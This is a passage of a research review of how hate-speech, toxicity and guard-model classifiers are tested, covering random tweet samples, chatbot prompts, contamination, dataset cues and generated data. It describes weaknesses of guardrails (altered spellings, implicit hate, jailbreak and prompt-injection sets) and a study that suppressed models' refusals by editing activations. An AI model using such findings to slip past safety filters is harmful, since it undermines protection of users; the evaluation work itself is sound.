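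The team also tested whether models miss the hostility because they fail to draw the conclusion. When the researchers added the argument's unstated premise, Qwen3-4B flagged 92% of the disguised texts, up from 23%. They infer that the model can recognize hate but cannot reconstruct the reasoning. They may be right, but a premise such as "this group harms our community" is openly hostile by itself, and a model might flag it without connecting it to the rest of the text.

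To check realism, the team collected 155 real examples of soft hate from X and mixed them with generated ones. Annotators told the two apart only 57% of the time, little better than chance. Running the twelve models on those 155 posts would be a useful next test, because no detector or filter had selected them. If the models' recall were also far lower on these posts than on openly hateful ones, the way SoftHateBench selected its texts could not explain the weakness.

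## Random samples of real posts and conversations

Researchers can't learn how a classifier performs on a platform from any of these test sets, because the contents of most public sets depend on keyword searches and those of the generated sets depend on prompts. In the persona study, for example, four classifiers caught 63% of the human abuse in CADD and 31% of the generated abuse. Their recall in use may be closer to 31% if CADD contains more swearing than Reddit does, or closer to 63% if the generated comments are unusually subtle. To measure recall in use, researchers have to label posts drawn at random, which is slow because nearly all of them are harmless.

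### One day of tweets

For *HATEDAY* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues labelled 240,000 random tweets. They started from an archive of all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). The archive captured each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, so Twitter had little time to delete any.

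Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as race or gender, while an offensive one contains other insults, threats or swearing. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most random tweets are plainly harmless, so this figure is a poor measure of agreement on the hateful ones.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The team therefore needed 720,000 judgements to find roughly 1,700 hateful tweets, only 31 of them in the Kenyan sample. The ratio of offensive to hateful tweets ranged from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese.

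The team then tested Perspective, using its score for identity attacks, along with the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers for each language and two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. All of these date from August 2024 or earlier, and none is a guard model. Each classifier scored the random tweets, a sample from existing academic datasets in the same language or from the same country, and HateCheck, the set of short functional tests. Mean average precision was 9.4% on the tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, which covers only six of the eight languages. In English, Perspective scored 10.1%, 58.9% and 95.1%. (The paper's appendix puts the middle figure at 52.9% without explaining the difference.)

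Tonneau and colleagues conclude that tests on academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. This is correct for a moderator, since far fewer of the flagged posts would be hateful than those tests suggest. But the lower scores on Twitter don't show that the classifiers are worse at recognizing hate there, because average precision depends heavily on how common hate is.

### How much of the drop comes from prevalence

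Only 0.4% of the English tweets are hateful, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.4%. Perspective's 10.1% is about 25 times as high.

The paper doesn't give the share of hateful texts in the other two sets, but the scores of its weakest English classifier allow a rough estimate. That model scored 0.6% on the tweets, which is hardly better than random. It scored 21.7% on the academic datasets and 65.9% on HateCheck. If it was close to random on those sets too, about 22% of the academic posts and 66% of the HateCheck cases are hateful. The HateCheck estimate fits the benchmark's design, in which 18 of the 29 tests contain hate. The estimate for the academic posts could be too high, since the model may have done better than random on them.

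If Perspective separated hateful from harmless text equally well everywhere, its precision would still depend on these shares. At a threshold where 58.9% of its flags on the academic posts are correct, the formula for precision implies that its recall is about five times its false positive rate. With the same ratio, only 2% of its flags would be correct where 0.4% of posts are hateful.

Average precision covers all thresholds, so a full estimate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The last column of the table assumes that the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them set to give an average precision of 58.9% on the academic datasets.

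| Test set (English) | Share hateful, and random score | Perspective's score | Score expected from prevalence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | about 66% | 95.1% | about 89% |
| Academic datasets | about 22% | 58.9% | (starting point) |
| Random tweets | 0.4% | 10.1% | about 3% |

The lower prevalence of hate on Twitter would by itself reduce Perspective's score from 58.9% to about 3%, but the score fell only to 10.1%. Even if only 15% of the academic posts are hateful, the expected score is about 6%. The bell curves behind these estimates are a simplification, and the English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets, so the 10.1% has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way. Still, the scores don't suggest that Perspective recognizes hate less well on Twitter than in academic datasets. It may even do slightly better on Twitter, because a random harmless tweet is usually about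 an unrelated topic, while the harmless posts in an academic dataset often contain the same keywords as the hateful ones.

The team's analysis of moderation supports this without relying on bell curves. For most languages and countries, moderators who reviewed the 10% of tweets with the highest scores would see 70% to 90% of the hateful tweets. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful tweets this way has a false positive rate just under 10%. At HateDay's average prevalence, fewer than 6% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful, though most would be on an evenly split test set. Reviewing a tenth of English tweets would mean reading 5.1 million a day. If moderators reviewed only the top 1%, they would see 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples.

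The classifiers rank differently on random tweets than on the usual test sets. Prevalence cannot explain this, since every classifier is tested on the same share of hate in any one set. On the Spanish academic datasets, Perspective had the lowest score of four classifiers, at 50.9%, and the open model RoBERTuito had the highest, at 72.6%. On random Spanish tweets, Perspective scored 34.1% and RoBERTuito 8.2%, a difference far larger than the margins of error. In English, a model trained on human-written adversarial examples scored 98.7% on HateCheck, higher than Perspective, but only 4.2% on random tweets. Anyone who chose a classifier by its score on the usual test sets could easily have picked one that does worse on real tweets. The change in ranking is stronger evidence against those sets than the drop from 40% to 9.4%.

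The two general-purpose models had lower average precision on the tweets than the best trained classifiers, but this may be partly due to the scoring method. The team asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of yes answers as the tweet's score. This allows only four possible scores, so many tweets are tied and the model can't rank the clearest cases first. The results also provide little evidence about larger or newer models.

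### Who the hate is aimed at

HateDay also shows that academic datasets don't match the mix of hate on Twitter. In two-thirds of the twelve samples, political hate made up a much larger share of the hateful tweets than of the topics academic datasets focus on. In the German sample, it was 66% of all hate. Gender-based hate was also often more common on Twitter than in the datasets, while religious hate was less common. The usual generated and functional sets don't fill the gap in political hate, because neither ToxiGen's 13 groups nor HateCheck's seven include party supporters.

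The classifiers' errors show a similar pattern. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best classifier for that sample did not rank it in the top 1%. Political hate was overrepresented among the misses in ten of the twelve samples, and religious hate was underrepresented in ten. One would expect this if classifiers learn best the kinds of hate in their training data.

However, some of the political misses may come from a difference in definition. One tweet labelled hateful says "Greens are vermin", but party supporters are not a protected group under definitions such as OpenAI's. New training examples would help only a classifier meant to catch such tweets.

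The team also compared the mix of targets in academic data with the mix in each random sample. The best classifier's average precision was higher when the two mixes matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. Average precision did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled examples available for a language, which suggests that more labelled data of the same kind would help little.

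The correlation of 0.76 probably overstates the importance of coverage, because the comparison does not adjust for prevalence. Perspective scored 42.9% in India, where the datasets closely match the tweets, but hate is also about four times as common there as in the English sample. By the same bell-curve method, Perspective would score about 26% at India's prevalence if its error rates were the same as those behind its 10.1% score in English. Prevalence could therefore account for about half of the difference between the two scores. The rest may come from better coverage or from more explicit hate.

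False alarms arise instead because classifiers confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample scored highest were offensive but not hateful. In English, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. The two kinds share much of their vocabulary, and offensive tweets are far more common on a platform, so even a modest tendency to confuse them produces many false alarms. HateDay counts these flags as errors, but if a platform's rules also ban insults, a moderator who reviews an offensive tweet has not wasted time.

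Other false alarms were neutral tweets that quoted hate speech to question it, or replies that might have been hateful but made no sense without the rest of the conversation. Hateful tweets that annotators had disagreed about were also more common among the misses. Some of the errors were therefore on tweets that people also find hard to classify.

### Prompts from a public chatbot

People write differently to a chatbot than to one another. Someone who wants an abusive message can ask for it politely, and a classifier trained on abusive posts may not flag the request. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts at random from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. They found that 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

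The sample is random, but its labels partly depend on a classifier. To save work, the researchers treated a prompt as harmless without reading it if Perspective gave it a score below about 0.04. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic prompts. They also left these unread prompts out when they evaluated classifiers, so toxic prompts make up a larger share of the evaluation data than of the prompts the demo received.

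In 2023 the established services missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of them, and OpenAI's moderation model caught 11.7%. Of the prompts they flagged, 91% and 84% respectively were toxic. Recall does not depend on prevalence, so the rarity of toxic prompts does not explain these misses the way it helps explain the drop in average precision on HateDay. Training data was at least part of the problem. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Jigsaw's comments, it caught 19% of the toxic prompts, while the same kind of model trained on ToxicChat's prompts caught 69%.

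Guard models do better, though published scores for the same model differ widely. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, from Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), which tested 15 guard models. Aegis 2.0 is a public set of labelled prompts from NVIDIA. In the Qwen report's scores for Qwen3Guard, "controversial" prompts count as unsafe.

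| Guard model | Aegis 2.0, Qwen | Aegis 2.0, Oblakov | ToxicChat, Qwen | ToxicChat, Oblakov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.1 | 86 | 68.9 | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85.0 | 85 | 65.1 | 55 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.4 | 76 | 53.8 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.6 | 71 | 51.3 | 26 |

The two teams' results agree almost exactly on Aegis 2.0, so the teams probably ran the models the same way. On ToxicChat the results differ by 10 to 25 points, most likely because the teams used different prompts or labels from the dataset, though neither team says so. The gap between Llama Guard 4's Aegis score in one report and its ToxicChat score in the other is about 20 or about 45 points, depending on which report each score comes from.

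Shieldstral had the highest ToxicChat score in the 2026 tests, at 61%. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 79% to 80% for those two open models and 81% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI tested with a short policy adapted from its internal ones, which may have raised these scores.

Guard models score much higher on purpose-written prompts than on real ones. In the Qwen report, Llama Guard 4 reached 97.2% on HarmBench. But every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. On a set where 7.1% of prompts are toxic, as in ToxicChat, it would score 13%.

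Qwen3Guard's two settings show how much false alarms lower scores on real prompts. When Qwen Team counted "controversial" prompts as safe, the 8B model's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 68.9% to 82.8%. On the first version of Aegis, the same change lowered F1 from 91.4% to 76.0%. A developer who tuned the model on Aegis would choose the stricter setting, which would block many more harmless requests from users like Vicuna's.

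Averaging F1 across datasets hides differences in the prevalence of unsafe prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their unweighted mean F1 on ToxicChat and two purpose-built sets, one of which, XSTest, is 44% unsafe. The mean therefore doesn't correspond to any single prevalence, although the article also reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed.

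ToxicChat is more than three years old, and its prompts came from visitors to an early chatbot demo, who were probably more eager to test the chatbot's limits than most users are today. A current sample might contain fewer jailbreaks. Its conversations might also be longer, but ToxicChat includes only the first prompt of each conversation.

### A self-harm detector moved from Reddit to chatbot logs

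In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) tested a small self-harm classifier on a public test set and on 20,000 logged texts from conversations with language models. The logged texts included both users' prompts and the models' replies. They trained the classifier on posts from two subreddits, with SuicideWatch supplying the positive examples and a forum for teenagers the negative ones. In a separate test, they had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts.

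| | Reddit test posts | Paraphrased posts | Conversation logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 69.9% | 36.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.3% | 30.2% |

Zhang and Ren describe the detector as almost unusable after deployment because it wrongly blocked so much, yet its false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. The percentages fit a log sample with 89 self-harm texts, of which the detector caught 32 while raising 74 false alarms. About half the Reddit test posts were positive, compared with fewer than one in 200 texts in the logs. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, only about 20% of its flags on the logs would have been correct, rather than the 30% it achieved. The false alarms came from the rarity of self-harm, so even a better test on Reddit posts would have revealed them only if it used a realistic prevalence.

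The drop in recall from 96% to 36% is a real failure, but the logs differ from the Reddit posts in topic, style and author, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from machine writing. The paraphrases are better evidence of that effect because they keep the topics and proportions of the original test. Recall on the paraphrases fell by 26 points.

Some of that drop may come from changes in meaning. The team reports that more than 98% of the paraphrases had a similarity score above 0.8 with the original, but one printed example with a score of 0.91 is much shorter than the original post and omits the writer's statement that they feel alone. Nobody relabelled the paraphrases, so it is unclear how many still express a risk of self-harm.

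The team collected harmless log texts that the detector had wrongly flagged and retrained the detector with these texts as a third class. On the logs, precision rose to 82% and recall to 93%. The jump in recall is surprising, because the added examples were all harmless. The team doesn't report whether it kept the 20,000 test texts separate from the training texts, so the retrained detector should be tested on new logs. On a second set of material from a platform for training language models, the retrained detector's precision was still only 30% to 38%, but that set contained very few self-harm texts.

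### Spellings that users altered

Random samples also contain deliberate misspellings, which people use to get past filters. Most generated test sets lack them, because language models spell correctly unless told otherwise. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) collects human-verified examples of altered spellings that people used for toxic words online. Earlier tests mostly used spellings generated by algorithms, which differ from the ones people choose.

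A tester can measure how much such spellings affect recall by scoring the same toxic comments twice, once spelled normally and once with the spelling of one word altered. The topic and prevalence stay the same, so any drop in recall comes from the spelling.

That comparison would measure how much altered spellings hurt a classifier's performance, but not how often a platform's users write them. A random sample could be used to estimate that frequency, but it would have to be large, because toxic posts are rare and only a small share of them will contain an altered word.

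## Leaked test items and cues specific to one dataset

A classifier can score too high on a public test set even if the set contains the right kinds of harm. Its training data may have included the test items, which is called contamination. A classifier that has memorized an insult will recognize it but perhaps little else. The classifier may also have learned cues that predict the label only within one dataset, such as a topic, author, platform or search keyword. For example, one that has learned to associate football with sexism will do well on new tweets collected the same way but will flag ordinary fans' posts in other data. Newly generated text seldom contains memorized items or these cues, so both problems can widen the gap between public and generated scores even when the generated texts are no harder.

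### Searching the training data for test items

*Baszta* (2026) reports that 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a public Polish test set, had leaked into the training data for Baszta, a small Polish safety classifier. So had 765 of the 900 items in an adversarial version of the set. The training data listed both test sets as sources, but nobody had checked. Baszta's F1 was 0.997 on PL-Guard and no worse on the adversarial version. On the Polish HateCheck, which had not leaked, it caught 54% of the hateful cases, and only 41% of those disguised with extra spaces. The developers excluded PL-Guard from their results.

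They found the leak by converting all texts to lower case, standardizing the spacing and looking for exact matches. This takes little compute, but it misses paraphrases and translations. Oblakov and colleagues searched the training data of their own guard model with a looser method that also counts partial matches. They found 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, 3.2% of ToxicChat and 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model), but only 0.07% of an English set translated from the same original prompts. If the model learned anything general from the Russian versions, its score on the English set is less independent of the training data than the 0.07% overlap suggests.

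Most testers can't run such a search because they don't have the training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) concludes that methods that don't search the training data detect contamination poorly. Guard models pose a further problem because their makers usually start from a general language model trained on much of the web. *Gate AI* (2026) considers it almost certain that popular public sets of prompt injections are in the training data of any modern model of this kind. Training on a web page that contains a test item probably helps a classifier less than training on the item with its label, but nobody outside the company that built the classifier can measure how much less.

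### Football, Wikipedia editing and other misleading cues

A hate speech classifier can owe much of its score to the way a dataset was collected. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined the Waseem dataset, then the most popular collection of abusive tweets. Many of its sexist tweets are about women as football commentators, so "commentator" and "football" are among the words that best predict abuse. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

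A classifier can also score well by learning the style and favourite subjects of particular users, because three accounts wrote almost all of the racist tweets in the dataset and more than 70% of the sexist ones.

The team also trained the classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. For each test dataset, the table compares the classifier's F1 (in percent) after training on that same dataset with its best F1 after training on any other. "Explicit" is the share of abusive texts that contain a word from a list of abusive words.

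| Test set | Explicit | Trained on same set | Best from another set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments | 77% | 88.2 | 84.7 | 3.5 |
| Founta (tweets) | 76% | 87.3 | 85.8 | 1.5 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 65% | 83.3 | 76.2 | 7.1 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 51% | 71.8 | 66.1 | 5.7 |
| Waseem (tweets) | 44% | 80.5 | 64.8 | 15.7 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 33% | 70.4 | 62.5 | 7.9 |

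The Waseem score fell about twice as far as any other. It had been surprisingly high for a dataset with so much implicit abuse, but after the change it was close to the scores on Warner and Kumar. The Jigsaw and Founta scores fell only slightly. Both datasets are random samples with extra abusive posts added, and most of their abuse is explicit, so a classifier can learn swearwords from one and use them on the other.

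Cues can also mark a text as harmless. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages by topic. They found that 58% of the harmless comments, but only 18% of the toxic ones, were about matters such as editing, sources and page deletion. Mentioning articles or links is therefore a good sign that a Wikipedia comment is harmless, but tweets rarely mention either. When the researchers removed all comments on these topics, 54% of the dataset, the classifier did as well as before on Wikipedia. On tweets, it caught more of the abuse and raised fewer false alarms.

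Some drops between datasets have causes other than misleading cues. The same classifier transferred best to tweets labelled abusive and worst to tweets labelled sexist, probably in part because Wikipedia's annotators were looking for rudeness rather than sexism. Yin and Zubiaga's review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), reports drops of 2 to 30 points in macro F1 in one comparison of four datasets and more than 30 points in some other studies. Those figures combine changes of topic, platform and definition. Researchers still use this kind of test. For example, *xList-Hate* (2026) trains on one hate speech dataset and tests on others.

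### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers train many current classifiers on a dozen or more datasets together. They usually mix the datasets and set aside a random share for testing, so nearly every test item closely resembles some of the training data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they instead train the classifier on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every dataset once.

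*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or code. The classifier was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability). Its inputs were the numbers Llama 3.1 8B computes internally while processing a prompt.

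The main measure was AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. This 8.4-point drop means that the chance of a random harmless prompt outscoring a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, ordinary splits inflated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

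Accuracy on individual datasets varied much more. Six of them have official test splits:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary split | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of that dataset, and deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts, so the smallest gaps between the accuracies could be due to sampling.

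Cues were easy to find in this collection. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, and 11 of these are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. In such a dataset, anything that reveals the source also reveals the label. For instance, every Mosscap prompt is malicious and follows the same message about a secret password, so a classifier could label them all correctly by recognizing that message. Fomin also trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But one-sided datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five mixed datasets.

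It is harder to show that the cues caused the drop. Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so the paper does not claim that they explain the gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a task. Without Mosscap, the training data contains no attempts to extract a password, so the classifier could miss some of them even if it relied on no false cues. The pooled AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers whose best thresholds varied widely, so part of the 8.4-point gap may come from scores on different scales.

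The method can also be too lenient. If two datasets are alike, leaving out one still lets the classifier learn from the other. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, and accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45% when Fomin left out both at once instead of one at a time. About a tenth of the collection were harmless prompts duplicated exactly across datasets, and leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in another. It also does not change the data Llama 3.1 was trained on before the experiment.

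These results suggest that a classifier's score on generated text is better compared with its score on a human-written dataset it never trained on than with the usual public score. If the classifier trained on one portion of a public dataset, its score on the test portion includes any help from cues specific to that dataset. A classifier that scores 15 points below that on unfamiliar human text and 17 points below it on generated text has shown almost no weakness specific to machine writing.

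### One attention head and the wording of Jigsaw

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked inside toxicity classifiers for signs that some datasets are easier for them than others. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, separately on Jigsaw's human comments and on ToxiGen's generated statements. Each model has 144 attention heads, small components that carry information from one word of a text to another. They switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero and measured how this affected classification of 10,000 test texts, half of them toxic. They also tested Llama Guard 2, which has 1,024 heads, on ToxiGen.

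| Model | Data | Accuracy | Loss without the top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw | 78.4% | 5.0 points |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 79.9% | 11.6 points |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 82.4% | 0.6 points |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 86.0% | 0.5 points |
| Llama Guard 2 | ToxiGen | 69.2% | 4.0 points |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga infer that toxicity in Jigsaw is more predictable from the words alone, so a model can rely heavily on one attention head, while ToxiGen's subtler statements require many heads. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Removing one head reduced Llama Guard 2's performance on ToxiGen nearly as much as it reduced BERT's on Jigsaw, so the pattern depends on the model as well as the data.

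The loss of accuracy also depends on how many of the test texts are toxic. When the researchers switched off two heads in the Jigsaw-trained RoBERTa, including the most important one, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on a test set that was 10% toxic and by 36.9 points on one that was 90% toxic. These figures imply that recall fell by about 41 points and the false positive rate by nearly 3. Raising the threshold would have a similar effect. The heads may hold most of the model's information about toxic words, or they may only raise its scores enough to cross the threshold. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, but AUC could because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

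Both Jigsaw-trained models were less accurate than their ToxiGen-trained counterparts, so Jigsaw was not the easier dataset, even if it is lexically simpler. One reason may be that Jigsaw's training comments are mostly harmless, which would make a classifier less likely to flag anything. RoBERTa's accuracy was 94% on Jigsaw's natural mix, where 7.9% of comments are toxic, and 80% on the balanced set. These figures imply that it caught only about 63% of toxic comments and flagged about 3% of harmless ones.

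The high scores on ToxiGen may partly reflect a cue specific to that dataset. The study used 60,000 ToxiGen statements, far more than human annotators have rated, so most of the labels must be prompt labels. The annotators' judgements match only about 74% of prompt labels, yet the fine-tuned models matched 82% to 86%. Unless the annotators missed a lot of toxicity, the models had partly learned to recognise which kind of prompt produced a statement. That cue would be as misleading as football in the Waseem tweets.

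Of the abusive comments in Jigsaw's Wikipedia set, 77% contain a listed abusive word, while about 2% of ToxiGen's statements contain a slur or swearword. Wiegand and colleagues' word-based classifier reached an F1 of 88% on the Jigsaw comments. Running it on human-rated ToxiGen statements would show how well it can detect toxicity there from words alone.

### Why new test items don't settle the matter

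One way to check for contamination is to write new test items. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guard models. The model with the best score on public prompts, 91.0%, got only 33.8% of 145 newly written prompts right. Contamination could explain this drop, but so could harder prompts. People who write prompts to test guard models tend to look for requests that the models will miss, and they may use indirect wording or professional excuses that are rare in the older sets. Accuracy can also change simply because the new set has a different share of harmless prompts.

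Sometimes a detector scores poorly on new items because they test for something it wasn't built to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) tested a detector from the company Protect AI that was built to recognize prompt injection. It had an F1 of 1.000 on one public test set and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, another public set, which the paper treats as unseen. The paper takes this as evidence of memorization, but JailbreakBench's prompts are mostly plain harmful requests, so an F1 of zero is unsurprising whatever the detector's training data contained. When Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, it caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password, but flagged none of the plain harmful requests.

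If a generator writes a test set after a classifier's training has ended, the classifier can't have trained on those items, unless the generator happened to repeat an existing text word for word. Bommarito (2026) makes this argument in *SHELF* for a generated library-cataloguing benchmark, but cautions that generating text after the cutoff doesn't remove other biases that come from machine writing, and that overlap checks can miss training on reworded test items.

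The generator may itself have trained on the public datasets, so its new texts could be close variations on old ones. SoftHateBench and TaeBench have a more direct connection, since both start from posts in public datasets, and ToxiGen's toxic prompts were built from posts on hate forums and Reddit. The classifier's developers may also have trained it on text from the same generator. These connections would raise the classifier's score on the generated set and could hide contamination of the public one. Once a generated set is published, developers can also train classifiers on it directly. ToxiGen has been public since 2022, and several classifiers have trained on it.

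A classifier's low score on newly generated text doesn't prove contamination, since the text may be harder to classify or unlike human writing. The persona study therefore could not confirm its suggestion that the classifiers had been trained on the public benchmarks.

### A test that would separate the causes

New human text, collected in the same way as the old, would be a much better check. For a keyword-based set of tweets, researchers would run the same search on posts written after the classifier's training ended, cap the number per author and have people label them under the original instructions. They would also match the two sets on target group, length and the share of explicit abuse. Mathematics has a precedent in GSM1k, a set of new school problems written to match an older test. Bommarito cites drops of up to eight points on it.

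Because new posts may still be harder, the researchers also need a control classifier that is known not to have been trained on the old test items. Suppose the suspect classifier catches 92% of the harmful texts in the old set and 78% in the new one, while the control catches 75% and 70%. The control's drop suggests that the new texts are about 5 points harder. The suspect classifier fell by 14 points, so the other 9 may come from contamination. Using several controls would be safer than relying on one, since classifiers differ in which texts they misclassify.

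To measure the effect of cues, the researchers would collect new human-written texts on other topics or from another platform, using the same definition of harm. A classifier that depends on the old topics or keywords should keep its score on the matched posts but score lower on the new texts. The researchers could also have a generator write texts with the same targets, topics and degree of explicitness as the matched human posts. If people confirm the labels of both sets, a lower score on the generated texts would be evidence that the classifier is weaker on machine writing.

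The sets must be fairly large. The margin of error on the 9-point estimate would be roughly 8 points with 400 harmful texts in each set, and about 5 points with 1,000.

Teams that can't collect that much data can follow *HateModerate* (2023), whose test portion contains only newly created examples absent from the training data of every classifier in the comparison. Where the training data is open, a team can also score the leaked and unleaked items of a public set separately. A much higher score on the leaked items would suggest memorization, though those items might also be easier.

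## Training on generated text as a check on its realism

A generated test set can match human posts in topic and explicitness and still not read like anything people write. One way to check is to train a model on generated toxic text and test it on human text. If the two are alike, the model should do about as well as one trained on human text.

This check can fail in either direction. If a generator writes 10,000 variations on five insults, a classifier trained on them learns little beyond those insults and does badly on human text. But each variation may be something a person could post, and a classifier that misses it has made a real mistake, so a poor training set can still contain good test items. Training can also succeed with unrealistic text, because a classifier doesn't have to learn how people write, only how to separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

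### Rewriting toxic comments politely

The clearest negative result comes from detoxification, the task of rewriting a toxic comment politely without changing its meaning. A model learns this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, took the neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset of human-written pairs, and had five language models write new toxic versions. They did the same with negative film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They altered the language models' internal activations to stop them from refusing. They then trained the same small model on each set of pairs and tested it on human comments from ParaDetox.

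Each rewrite got scores for style accuracy (whether it is no longer toxic), similarity to the original meaning, and fluency. The joint score multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the products, so a rewrite that fails on any one of them scores low.

| Toxic training text | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
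| Generated from ParaDetox | 0.794–0.868 | 0.619–0.645 | 0.844–0.862 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Generated from SST-2 | 0.812–0.875 | 0.472–0.559 | 0.764–0.801 | 0.322–0.362 |

Every classifier trained on generated text scored lower than the one trained on human text, by up to 0.159. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to the generated text's small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. The human data contains 390 different insults, and the generated sets contain 293 to 386. The most common swearword appears 6,080 times in the human data and 15,413 times in the text from Qwen3 32B.

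These counts don't explain the largest losses. The SST-2 sets contain more different insults on average than the generated ParaDetox sets (360 against 326), yet they produced much worse models. A model trained on too few insults would fail to remove unfamiliar ones, which would mainly lower its style accuracy, but with the SST-2 data similarity fell more than style accuracy. According to the paper, adding insults to an already negative review often distorts its meaning. Film reviews also differ from the test comments, whereas the human training data came from the same dataset as the test.

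In the fairer comparison, on ParaDetox, the joint score was about 5% to 11% lower. Repetition may well have contributed to the loss, but some generators were more repetitive than others. One word accounts for 56% of uses of the five most common swearwords in Qwen3 32B's text, compared with 42% in the human text and 41% in Llama 3 8B's. A test set with the same skew as Qwen3's text would largely measure whether a classifier recognizes that one word. The prompt also included an instruction to add profanity if possible.

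### Classifiers trained on generated text

Classifiers have benefited more from generated text, though not consistently. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reported large gains in hate speech detection from adding generated tweets to the training data. The generated tweets contained hateful words that the original data lacked.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, tried a similar method with GPT-3 Curie on six datasets: four of English hate speech, one of German toxic comments and one of condescending language. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each dataset's toxic texts and another on its harmless ones. A classifier then discarded any output that did not clearly fit its intended label. Adding the remaining texts raised the best macro F1 on condescending language from 71.8% to 73.7% but did not raise it on any of the other five datasets.

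Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that a harm filter prevented GPT-3 from writing useful hate speech. However, their classifier kept 57% of the toxic texts modelled on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, 23% of the condescending ones and 4% of those modelled on Davidson's tweets. A harm filter alone would be unlikely to produce that order. They also report errors in their data, including Spanish tweets in an English training set and, in two datasets, test texts that had leaked into the training data.

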